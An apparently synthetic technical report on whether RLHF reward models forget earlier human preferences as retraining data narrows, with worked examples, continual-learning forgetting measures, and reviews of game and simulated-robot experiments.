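# Whether reward models forget earlier human preferences as query distributions narrow

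## How reward models are retrained, and what counts as forgetting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. People pick the better of two outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any output. Developers then train the original system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in preparing a language model for users (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

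Developers usually retrain the reward model as the policy improves, using comparisons of the policy's newer outputs. These outputs contain fewer of the old mistakes, so the comparisons carry less information about those mistakes. If the reward model becomes less accurate on them, it could start giving high scores to outputs that people previously rejected, and the policy, which trains on those scores, could start producing them again. How likely this is depends a good deal on how developers retrain the reward model.

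### One round of training

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was.

Most reward models then rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

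$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 gives about 0.88. To train the reward model, developers take each comparison, with prompt $x$, chosen output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, and minimise the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when the chosen output is 2 points below. A training step therefore changes the scores a lot when the model ranks the outputs in the wrong order, and very little when it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

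Adding the same constant to every score leaves this formula unchanged, so a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a score of 3 from its successor. Successive reward models can instead be compared by their accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used in training) in which the output people preferred gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The loss covers only the comparisons in the training set, so it doesn't determine the score of an output unlike any of those.

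With the reward model in hand, the developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy's starting point. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the kind of output in the reward model's training comparisons, while a small $\beta$ leaves more room both to raise the score and for overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The penalty applies only to the policy and does not limit changes to the reward model's weights.

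### Why developers collect new comparisons, and why these narrow

Training changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score outputs unlike the ones it was trained on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) treats this problem as central. The usual remedy is to repeat the training cycle with new comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic train the best policy they can, have people compare its outputs, add these comparisons to the old ones, and then train a new reward model and a new policy. Their first reward models had been trained on few very good outputs, and they expected the newer policy to supply more. Meta collected annotations in weekly batches for much the same reason.

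OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also allows for repeated rounds, though most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through RLHF. Repeated rounds are now normal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep updating both the comparisons and the reward models. Ideally, comparisons are on-policy, meaning that the current policy produced both outputs. Lambert points out that practitioners use the term loosely, for data from the same family of models, and that the need for on-policy data is less well documented than its popularity suggests.

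Fresh comparisons solve one problem but can create another, because they include few examples of behavior that training has made rare. Suppose a chatbot insults the user in a fraction $p$ of its replies, and the developers draw two replies independently for each prompt. A comparison then pairs an insulting reply with a civil one with probability $2p(1-p)$. If one reply in five is insulting, about 3,200 of every 10,000 comparisons are such pairs. If training cuts the rate to one in a hundred, about 198 are, and at one in a thousand, about 20. The later batch may consist mostly of close calls between two civil replies, one slightly clearer than the other, and contain almost nothing about insults.

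RLHF also tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which gives annotators a narrower range to compare even when no fault is involved. The Anthropic researchers worried about this and gave their annotators several versions of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds. This helps with an old fault only if one of those versions still has it.

The narrowing is in a sense a sign of success, since there is little reason to pay people to reject insults that the chatbot no longer writes. But the reward model still has to score insults low, because the low score helps keep the policy from writing them in the next round of training.

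### Staleness, forgetting and changed preferences

A reward model can judge poorly for different reasons. Low accuracy on new outputs that it never trained on is called staleness. The model hasn't lost anything it learned, just as a baking judge who trained on bread hasn't lost any knowledge when she makes mistakes assessing éclairs, which she never learned about.

A reward model forgets when it loses accuracy on comparisons that it earlier judged well. Similarly, a bread judge who has spent ten years judging only superb loaves might fail to notice that a loaf is raw in the middle, though she would have caught it ten years earlier.

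Or suppose the public used to prefer soft white bread and now prefers sourdough. If the judge reverses her old verdicts, she disagrees with her records because they are out of date. A reward model that follows a real change in preferences like this one is working correctly.

Staleness lowers a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons before retraining, while forgetting lowers its accuracy on old comparisons afterward. A change in people's preferences is harder to detect because it also lowers accuracy on old comparisons. The only sure test is to show people the old pairs again and see whether they still make the same choices. Lambert stresses that human preferences drift, and a company can also cause a shift by rewriting its instructions to annotators.

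In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a measure of forgetting must not count a justified change of belief as a loss. They consider accuracy-based measures unreliable at making this distinction, and instead define forgetting through the consistency of a learner's predictions before and after an update. Their objection is much stronger for matters of taste, such as how long a reply should be, than for insults, which people presumably still dislike. Accuracy on old comparisons can still measure forgetting as long as people would make the same choices now.

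The policy can also lose an ability while the reward model stays accurate, because the two have separate weights. If a chatbot's French gets worse, the developers can score one of its good old replies and one of its bad new ones with the current reward model. If the old reply still scores higher, the problem is probably in the policy's training.

### Three ways to retrain

The simplest approach is to discard the old reward model and train a new one on only the latest round of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues include this among their options, starting each reward model from the same base model with a randomly initialised layer for producing the score. The new model lacks whatever the old one learned from earlier comparisons, unless the latest ones happen to cover it too. For example, the base model can represent insults, because its training text will have included plenty of them, but it has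 no link between an insult and a low score. It is reasonable to call this forgetting when each reward model takes over the job of the last, because the effect on the policy is the same as if a single network had forgotten, even though the new network was never trained on the old comparisons.

A warm start keeps the previous weights and continues training on the newest comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind update the reward model this way after every batch of 64 prompts. This takes little compute and begins with the old knowledge in place, but further training can overwrite that knowledge because the loss on the new batch contains no term for the old comparisons.

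A reward model with only two weights, one for politeness and one for clarity, shows when overwriting happens. Suppose the first round of training gives politeness a large positive weight. Later, people compare civil replies and pick the clearer ones. If those replies are all equally polite, the new comparisons don't change the politeness weight, whereas a new model trained only on them would keep that weight near its starting value of zero. But clear replies are often a little blunter. When the clearer reply is also the blunter one, the update that rewards clarity lowers the politeness weight, and enough of these updates can bring it to zero. Real reward models have billions of weights that serve many purposes, so this kind of side effect is hard to rule out.

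Cumulative retraining uses every comparison collected so far. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in its formal definition of the procedure, in which each new comparison is added to the dataset and the next reward model minimises a loss over all of it. An update that ruins the model's judgement of insults now raises the loss, so training discourages it.

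This protection weakens over time, though. If rounds are of equal size, the first makes up half the data after two rounds and a tenth after ten, and a model of limited capacity may become less accurate on it while improving on the rest. Cumulative retraining also preserves judgements that people have since abandoned. It takes more computation too, since ten rounds of 10,000 comparisons mean processing 550,000 training examples, counting one pass per round, against 100,000 for either of the other methods. Developers can reduce this computation by mixing in only a sample of the old comparisons (replay), or can penalise changes to the reward model during a warm start (a form of regularization).

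The names in the literature don't reliably indicate which method a team used. Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF" trains new reward models each round on old and new comparisons together. Asghari and colleagues use "online RLHF" to mean continuing from the previous reward model's weights and training on the newest batch, and "periodic RLHF" to mean retraining from the initial weights on all comparisons collected so far.

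### Measuring what a reward model has lost

The measures of forgetting come from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies models trained on a sequence of tasks, with little or no chance to revisit earlier ones. The goal is for a model to learn each new task without getting worse at the earlier ones, and if possible to get better at them. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) applied the field's standard measures to human preference data in *COPR*. For a reward model, each round of comparisons counts as a task.

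*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) starts from a table, which this report calls the accuracy matrix. Entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy of the model after round $i$ on held-out comparisons from round $j$. To build the matrix, developers have to set aside some comparisons in every round, as Meta did with 1,000 from each batch for *Llama 2*. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a matrix for a deployed chatbot. The numbers below are invented.

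| | Round 1 comparisons | Round 2 comparisons | Round 3 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model after round 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Reward model after round 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Reward model after round 3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Scores are best compared within a column, where the test stays the same. Across a row the test changes, and later rounds may be harder because two good replies are more difficult to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Staleness appears above the diagonal. The second reward model scores only 0.62 on round 3, while the third, which was trained on that round, scores 0.74. Forgetting appears below the diagonal, as accuracy on round 1 drops to 0.70 after rising from 0.80 to 0.84.

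Backward transfer condenses this into one number. After $T$ rounds, it is the average change in accuracy on each earlier round since the model first trained on it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

In the example this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.70-0.80)+(0.71-0.75)] = -0.07$. A negative value means forgetting.

The calculation ignores the temporary rise to 0.84. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, think that a mistake, since the model has lost everything it had at its best, including what it picked up later. Their forgetting measure, written here for the last round, compares the present with the highest earlier accuracy:

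$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

This gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.84-0.70)+(0.75-0.71)] = 0.09$, where a positive value means forgetting. This measure is paired with "intransigence", the shortfall on the newest round compared with a model trained on all the data together. If that reference model scored 0.78 on round 3, the intransigence would be 0.04. The pairing makes sense because a reward model that never changes forgets nothing but becomes outdated.

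Backward transfer figures are comparable only between papers that define the term the same way. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a test of continual learning on images, defines it as the average of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. For the matrix above, this definition gives 0.75, while the earlier formula gives −0.07.

All of these measures are averages, so they can hide the losses that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 held-out comparisons from round 1 involve invented citations. If a reward model used to get all 20 right and now performs at chance, it gets about 10 wrong, and its accuracy on the round falls by 0.01. That is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.013 for an accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 comparisons. A developer who wants to know whether the reward model still recognises invented citations needs a larger set of comparisons involving them, reported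 in a separate column.

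## What theory predicts when queries follow the current policy

The previous section described how rewarding clarity can reduce the weight a reward model gives to politeness. An equally small numerical model shows how much of an old judgement survives retraining, and that the loss can happen even when the reward model has enough capacity to represent everything it needs to.

### A reward model with two weights

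Suppose an early chatbot writes answers so short that they leave out half of what the user wanted. When people compare two of these answers, they usually prefer the longer one. Training on their choices makes the chatbot long-winded, so people comparing two of its new answers usually prefer the shorter one. Nobody has changed their mind, and people would still pick the longer answer if they saw the old pairs again.

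Let $d$ be the difference in length between two answers, and let $s$ be 1 if the current policy wrote them and 0 if an earlier policy did. The reward model's margin, meaning the first answer's score minus the second's, is

$$m = w_1 d + w_2 d s$$

The weight $w_1$ applies to length in every answer, while $w_2$ is a correction for the current policy's answers only. A real reward model has no label for the source of an answer, but features of the newer writing style could identify the current policy's answers.

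Suppose the first answer is always one unit longer, so $d = 1$. In the old comparisons, people choose the longer answer 88% of the time. Since $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, the loss is lowest at $w_1 = 2$. The weight $w_2$ has no effect when $s = 0$, so it stays at its starting value of 0. In the new comparisons, people choose the longer answer 12% of the time, so the best margin is −2, and any $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to −2 will produce it.

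The developers continue training on the new comparisons alone. If a share $q$ of people choose the longer answer, the slope of the average loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - q$. When $s = 1$, a change in either weight has the same effect on the margin, so each step of gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount:

$$\Delta w_1 = \Delta w_2 = -\eta\,(\sigma(m) - q)\,d$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each step. At the start the slope is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ both weights fall by 0.076. The steps shrink as the margin approaches −2. By then the sum of the weights has fallen by 4, so each weight has fallen by 2, leaving $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = -2$.

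This reward model judges the current chatbot's answers correctly. But its margin on an old pair is now zero, so the predicted chance that people prefer the longer answer has dropped from 0.88 to 0.50. Training on the old and new comparisons together prevents this drop, because the old comparisons keep $w_1$ at 2 and fitting the new ones then requires lowering $w_2$ to −4.

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Predicted preference for the longer answer, old pairs | Same, new pairs |
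|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Old, then new only (warm start) | 0 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| New only, from zero weights | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Old and new together | 2 | −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Discarding the old reward model does even more damage here than a warm start, because the fresh model ranks the old pairs backwards. A warm-started model can also rank them backwards. If people disliked the long-winded answers so much that the new margin had to be −4, its weights would finish at −1 and −3.

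The model forgets because both judgements depend on $w_1$. If it had one weight for length in old answers and another for length in new answers, training on the new comparisons would not change the old judgement. A lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting, since two weights are enough to fit both rounds exactly.

### Which comparisons interfere with each other

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models trained with squared error. When many sets of weights fit the new data equally well, gradient descent ends at the set closest to the old weights. In the example, (0, −2) is 2.8 units from the starting weights (2, 0), while (2, −4), which would have preserved the old judgement, is 4 units away. Evron and colleagues assume that a single set of weights could fit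 every task, so the forgetting they find can't come from a lack of capacity either.

Evron and colleagues also show that a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the correct answers are, exactly when every angle between the two tasks' inputs is either 0 or 90 degrees. At 0 degrees the inputs fully overlap, so fitting the new data preserves the old judgements. At 90 degrees, training on the new data doesn't affect them. In the two-weight example, old comparisons lie along (1, 0) and new ones along (1, 1). They are 45 degrees apart, which is the worst case in the analysis of two tasks seen once each.

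One of their constructions looks a little like iterated RLHF. Each task is similar to the one before, but the last is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones, and with enough tasks the forgetting approaches its maximum. A policy that changes slightly in every round could produce a similar sequence. The construction is designed to cause forgetting, and real training may cause much less, but small changes between rounds don't guarantee that the total loss stays small over many rounds.

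Returning to old tasks greatly reduces forgetting. Suppose the developers of the two-weight model alternate between the old and new comparisons, training fully on each. After successive turns on the new comparisons, $w_1$ is 0, then 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the prediction on old pairs recovers from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.85. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero whenever a fixed set of tasks recurs, either in a cycle or at random. In RLHF without stored comparisons, the old comparisons recur only if the policy returns to its old outputs.

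*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) finds that in a linear model with two regression tasks, having more parameters than the tasks need can reduce forgetting. A plausible reason is that unrelated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, but developers can't count on old and new comparisons being unrelated.

As before, comparisons between equally polite answers don't change the politeness weight, unless the developers use weight decay, a common training setting that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update, whether or not the data involve it. If that number is 0.9999, a weight of 2 falls to 0.74 after 10,000 updates, and the predicted preference drops from 0.88 to 0.68. Accuracy on old comparisons wouldn't change, because the ranking stays the same, but the policy would get less reward for being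 polite.

### When the best-fitting scores depend on the policy

In the two-weight example, one set of scores fits people's choices in both rounds. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that when no such scores exist, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that produced the data, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

Their argument gives each output its own freely adjustable score and draws both outputs in every comparison from the same policy $\pi$. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that the best-fitting scores $r^\pi$ must satisfy, for every output $y$ that the policy can produce,

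$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\sigma(r^\pi(y) - r^\pi(y'))\big]$$

The left side is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to a random output of the policy, and the right side is the reward model's prediction of it. The fitted scores therefore give the correct average win rate for each output, but they can be wrong about individual pairs if the errors cancel out. When the policy changes how often it produces each output, the errors stop cancelling and the scores have to change. Munos and colleagues prove that if the fitted model gets the probability wrong for even one pair, some other policy with the same possible outputs has different best-fitting scores.

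Preferences that run in a circle show the effect. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Pooling the choices of people who each have a consistent ranking can produce such a circle. If the policy writes all three answers equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. Now suppose the policy almost stops writing C and splits its output between A and B. The best fit then scores A 0.69 above B, which correctly predicts that two thirds of people prefer A, and places C halfway between them. The reward model now ranks C below A, although most people prefer C, and no amount of extra data from this policy would correct the mistake.

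Cumulative retraining would reduce this effect by keeping old comparisons with C in the data, but no set of scores can represent all three preferences correctly.

The argument doesn't apply if a Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly. The correct score differences are then the same whichever policy wrote the outputs, provided that every output has some chance of appearing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, make a similar point and call this independence fragile because it relies on such a strict assumption about preferences. The two-weight example meets that assumption, but the reward model still forgets because the old answers no longer appear in the data. Many weights fit the new comparisons, and gradient descent arrives at bad ones.

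Munos and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs to relearn the reward model completely in each iteration. They propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts the choice. Its ideal prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often the policy writes those answers, so developers could keep the model and train it further on new data. They acknowledge that some dependence would return if the data were limited or the model imperfect. Shared weights could also cause problems, since the margin in the two-weight example could come from a preference model too.

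### Does it matter if the old scores are wrong?

A policy in training receives scores only for outputs it generates. If it never generates insults, the reward model's score for insults doesn't affect the update. This suggests that forgetting is harmless, or even useful if it frees capacity for scoring current outputs better.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) support this view on theoretical grounds in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that each policy update should use the reward model that best predicts people's choices between that policy's outputs. When a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the original policy's outputs generally isn't the best fit to the current one's, however much data the developers have. They correct for this with importance weighting, which gives an old comparison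 more influence if the current policy is more likely to produce its outputs. By their standard, a reward model loses nothing important when it gets worse at judging outputs the policy no longer produces, though their concern is with reward models going out of date, and they don't claim that forgetting is safe.

The argument is sound for a single update, but the policy's later outputs depend on the scores. A low score for insults still matters after the policy stops producing them, because it helps keep them from returning.

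### How a forgotten fault could return

Suppose the original chatbot insults the user in 20% of its replies. The first reward model scores an insulting reply 2 points below a civil one, and training makes insults rare. The next comparisons are therefore mostly between civil replies. Retraining on them changes weights that the reward model also uses to detect insults, which shrinks or closes the 2-point gap. When policy training resumes and the chatbot happens to write an insult, the reward model penalises it less or not at all, so training does less to discourage further insults.

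How far the insults come back depends on the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the score minus this penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If all insulting replies have one score and all civil replies another, the trained policy's odds of an insult are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp(g/\beta)$, where $g$ is the insult score minus the civil score. The reference can be the original model or the previous round's policy, and the choice matters a lot. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first round cuts insults from 20% to 0.46%. The next round could go as follows.

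| Insult's score relative to a civil reply | Insult rate, original model as reference | Insult rate, previous policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (nothing forgotten) | 0.46% | 0.008% |
| −1 (half forgotten) | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| 0 (wholly forgotten) | 20% | 0.46% |
| +1 (insults score higher) | 65% | 3.3% |

When the original model is the reference, the penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that insults people. If the reward model forgets half the score difference, the insult rate rises sevenfold, even though the reward model still ranks every such pair correctly and would pass an accuracy test. If it forgets the whole difference, the insult rate returns to its original level.

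The previous policy is a safer reference in this respect, since it already avoids insults. If the reward model becomes indifferent to them, the rate stays where it was. A reward model that favours insults can still bring them back, but the penalty limits the increase in any one round. If the error persists, the increases accumulate, because each new reference starts with a higher rate of insults. At a relative score of +1, the rate would rise from 0.46% to 3.3%, 20% and then 65% over three rounds.

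A larger $\beta$ makes the policy respond less to both wrong and correct scores. At $\beta = 2$, the mistaken extra point multiplies the odds of an insult by 1.6 instead of 7.4, but the correct score in the first round would have reduced insults only from 20% to 8.4%.

These figures describe a policy trained to its optimum, but real training uses a limited sample of replies. A policy that continues from the previous round and insults one user in a million may never produce an insult during training, so the reward model's wrong score for insults would have no effect. If the developers start every round from the original model, a fifth of the first replies are insults, and the reward model must score them correctly from the start. Accuracy on old outputs matters most in this second case, because the policy produces them again in every round.

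A relapse can also correct itself. If 3.3% of replies were insulting, about 630 of the next 10,000 comparisons would pair an insulting reply with a civil one. People would reject the insults, and the reward model could relearn to score them low. Theory therefore suggests a cycle of relapse and recovery more than a permanent decline. The danger is greatest if the developers release a policy before the next round of comparisons.

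Policies can return to old outputs even when nothing has been forgotten. Chen and colleagues study methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and assume that the true preferences are known. When those preferences are cyclic, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the policy can cycle through the answers indefinitely. Mixing in comparisons from a fixed source makes this less likely, as does keeping the reference policy fixed. If two thirds of people prefer each answer in the cycle to the next and all comparisons are on-policy, their formula predicts cycling when the KL coefficient is below about 0.10 with a fixed reference. That threshold rises to about 0.22 if the reference is a blend weighted 90% towards the current policy. If the reference copies the current policy completely, training is always unstable.

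Circular preferences may be uncommon, though. Chen and colleagues built tables of preferences among four responses from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, and only 118 of the 5,042 tables they kept contained a circular preference. This was despite picking the quality to judge by, such as helpfulness, at random for each pair, which makes circles more likely. Most of the tables had a consistent ranking, which carries a different risk. When the reference follows the current policy completely, the policy eventually puts nearly all its probability on the top response, so later on-policy comparisons contain almost nothing else.

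### When the policy shapes the next reward model

Narrow comparisons can also harm a policy without making the reward model forget. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the policy exploits a reward model's mistakes and thereby determines the data used to train the next reward model. They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy, with weights $\theta$) moves first and a follower (the reward model, with weights $\phi$) responds. The term $\phi^*(\theta)$ denotes the reward model that best fits the judgements of a given policy's outputs.

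If $J$ is the policy's usual objective (score minus KL penalty), its full rate of change has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Standard training uses only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the steering term, accounts for how today's outputs will change tomorrow's scores. Gauthier and colleagues show that including it amounts to adding a bonus or penalty to each output's score. In a simplified version, this correction is

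$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is true quality and the last factor measures how strongly training on the output would change its own score. Overrated outputs lose points and underrated ones gain them, because retraining on accurate judgements will move their scores in those directions anyway.

Without the correction, policy training treats a high score that reflects an error the same as one that reflects quality. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and the developers retrain the reward model on those outputs. In Gauthier and colleagues' main account, this retraining reinforces the errors. Their appendix gives a somewhat different account, in which the reward model may correct an error, but by then the policy has moved on to other outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately. They call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

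The appendix version resembles how forgotten scores could bring back old faults, but it doesn't require forgetting. The reward model can overrate outputs it never learned to judge. Forgetting would add more of these errors, including some on outputs the policy used to write.

A simple case in the paper shows how narrow data can preserve an error. An output is a list of numbers $y$, its score is a weighted sum of them, and a cost on large outputs stands in for the KL penalty. The policy's best output always points in the same direction as the reward model's weight vector. Retraining on that one output can change the vector's length but not its direction, so a slight initial error in direction remains. Under the paper's conditions, the policy also overshoots the best point along that line. Weights that new comparisons don't change retain earlier errors as well as what the model learned correctly.

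Gauthier and colleagues simulate a similar loop with 50-number outputs, of which only the first three numbers affect true quality. Under standard training, the policy increasingly exploits the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its score rises while true quality falls. Their corrected method, foresighted policy optimization, ends up close to the best output. Standard training fails even with a penalty on large outputs, so a penalty that limits the policy's movement isn't always enough.

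A second simulation, which uses a small neural network as the reward model, bears more directly on forgetting. Each of its 4,000 iterations adds five newly judged outputs, and the reward model trains on a buffer of the most recent ones. With standard training and a buffer of 50, the policy improves at first and then drifts away from the best output. Buffers of 1 and 500 don't reliably prevent this either, but keeping the full history, which reaches 20,000 outputs, lets the policy approach the best output. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each also largely eliminates the drift, even with a buffer of 50.

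The benefit of a full history is consistent with forgetting being part of the cause, but it doesn't prove it, because Gauthier and colleagues tracked the true quality of the policy's outputs, not the reward model's accuracy on old ones. A longer history also gives the reward model more data and a wider range of examples, which could also explain the benefit. Scoring the early outputs again with each later reward model would help separate these explanations.

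Their language-model experiment is more realistic but provides less evidence about collapse. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and a frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judges. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest selection score, which was also used in the reward model's next comparison. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable. Another language model then compared the finished policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

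Leaving out ties, the corrected policy won 63% of its comparisons with the standard one. But this version chose among the eight responses using the simulated judge's own preferences, information that standard training lacked. A more practical version, which estimates the correction from recent changes in the reward model, won 55%, again leaving out ties, which made up 374 of the 817 comparisons. That advantage is modest and comes from a single training run of each method. The comparisons are all between trained policies, so they don't establish that standard training made the original model worse.

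In the theory, a policy with foresight accounts for its effect on the reward model, but it is still optimised for high scores later. This favours good outputs if the judgements used in retraining are accurate, as they are in these simulations. If human judges share a blind spot, foresight could favour outputs that train the next reward model to repeat their mistake.

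## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Early large experiments on learning from comparisons used video games and simulated robots. These tasks have a built-in true score, such as points or running speed. Researchers can hide this score from the policy, train a reward model on comparisons, and then check the result against the score. They can also replace the human judge with a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true score.

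### Comparisons from the start of training only

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. Judges watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The policy and the reward model trained at the same time, so judges kept comparing new clips of the policy's recent behavior.

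In one test, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, about 5,000 for each Atari game and 700 for each robot task, all judged by a program. The policies did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so a rally could go on forever. The researchers explain that the policy's behavior had changed while the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins very few, so early clips probably contained little information about scoring.

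This is staleness, because the reward model had never properly learned the value of scoring and no newer comparisons arrived to overwrite the older ones.

Forgetting is more likely to appear in the full method. On Atari, the researchers collected 500 comparisons from a random policy, then gradually slowed collection to half the initial rate after 5 million frames and about a tenth after 45 million. They wanted a good reward model early but still needed some comparisons of new behavior. The exact schedule may not matter much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared constant, falling and rising rates with the same total number of comparisons and found little difference on most of its robot tasks.

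Christiano and colleagues also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight as the total grew. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, the reward model had stopped training on 2,500 of them by the end. All 500 from the random policy had been dropped by the time the total reached 3,500, which on the planned schedule happens in the first third of the run. From then on, this was a warm start on a sliding window of data. The researchers reported game scores but not accuracy on the dropped comparisons, so it isn't clear whether the reward model forgot them. The policies still improved on most games, so any forgetting wasn't severe enough to prevent that.

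Human judges added another kind of narrowing because contractors worked at uneven rates. Christiano and colleagues say this can concentrate comparisons in narrow parts of the state space, the range of situations a game can produce. If contractors do most of the work in one afternoon, most of the comparisons show the policy as it played that afternoon. The researchers list uneven work rates, contractors' mistakes and disagreements between contractors as possible reasons why human comparisons often worked slightly less well than the program's. They didn't test these explanations separately.

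### Fine-tuning a robot's reward model on new preferences

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of forgetting. They took reward models that had already learned a task and trained them further on a small number of comparisons about style. For example, a simulated robot arm had to close a drawer, and the new comparisons favored keeping the arm on the right. The original reward model had learned from 5,000 comparisons, and the new set contained 200 or 400.

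Ordinary fine-tuning, which started from the earlier weights and trained on the new comparisons alone, produced a reward model that gave high scores to only a narrow range of movements. A policy could learn to stay on the right without closing the drawer, perhaps by pushing the table instead. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The program that judged the comparisons still counted closing the drawer, because it added the style score to the original task score. To imitate a person, it deliberately made errors in about 10% of its choices.

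The researchers measured the loss in two ways. One was the EPIC distance between the original reward function and each adapted one, which they calculated on the drawer task. This measure ignores some differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as the scale of the scores. The distance was 0.327 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.216 with their own method, FLoRA. SURF, which adds comparisons that the reward model labels itself, gave 0.257. Co-training, which combines the original and new comparisons, gave 0.311. A smaller distance isn't always better, because the new style should change the reward function somewhat. A model that ignored the new comparisons would have a distance of zero.

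The second measure was how well policies trained on the adapted reward models performed on the original task. The table shows true scores averaged over five runs, using the smaller of the two sets of new comparisons for each task. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Original task | New comparisons | Fine-tuning | Co-training | SURF | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 200 | 2,971 | 2,432 | 3,506 | 3,576 |
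| Press a button | 200 | 210 | 1,035 | 738 | 1,044 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 200 | 393 | 952 | 1,258 | 1,134 |
| Walk on two legs | 50 | 328 | 561 | 577 | 482 |
| Run (Cheetah) | 20 | 210 | 294 | 226 | 429 |
| Walk on four legs | 50 | 99 | 123 | 146 | 166 |

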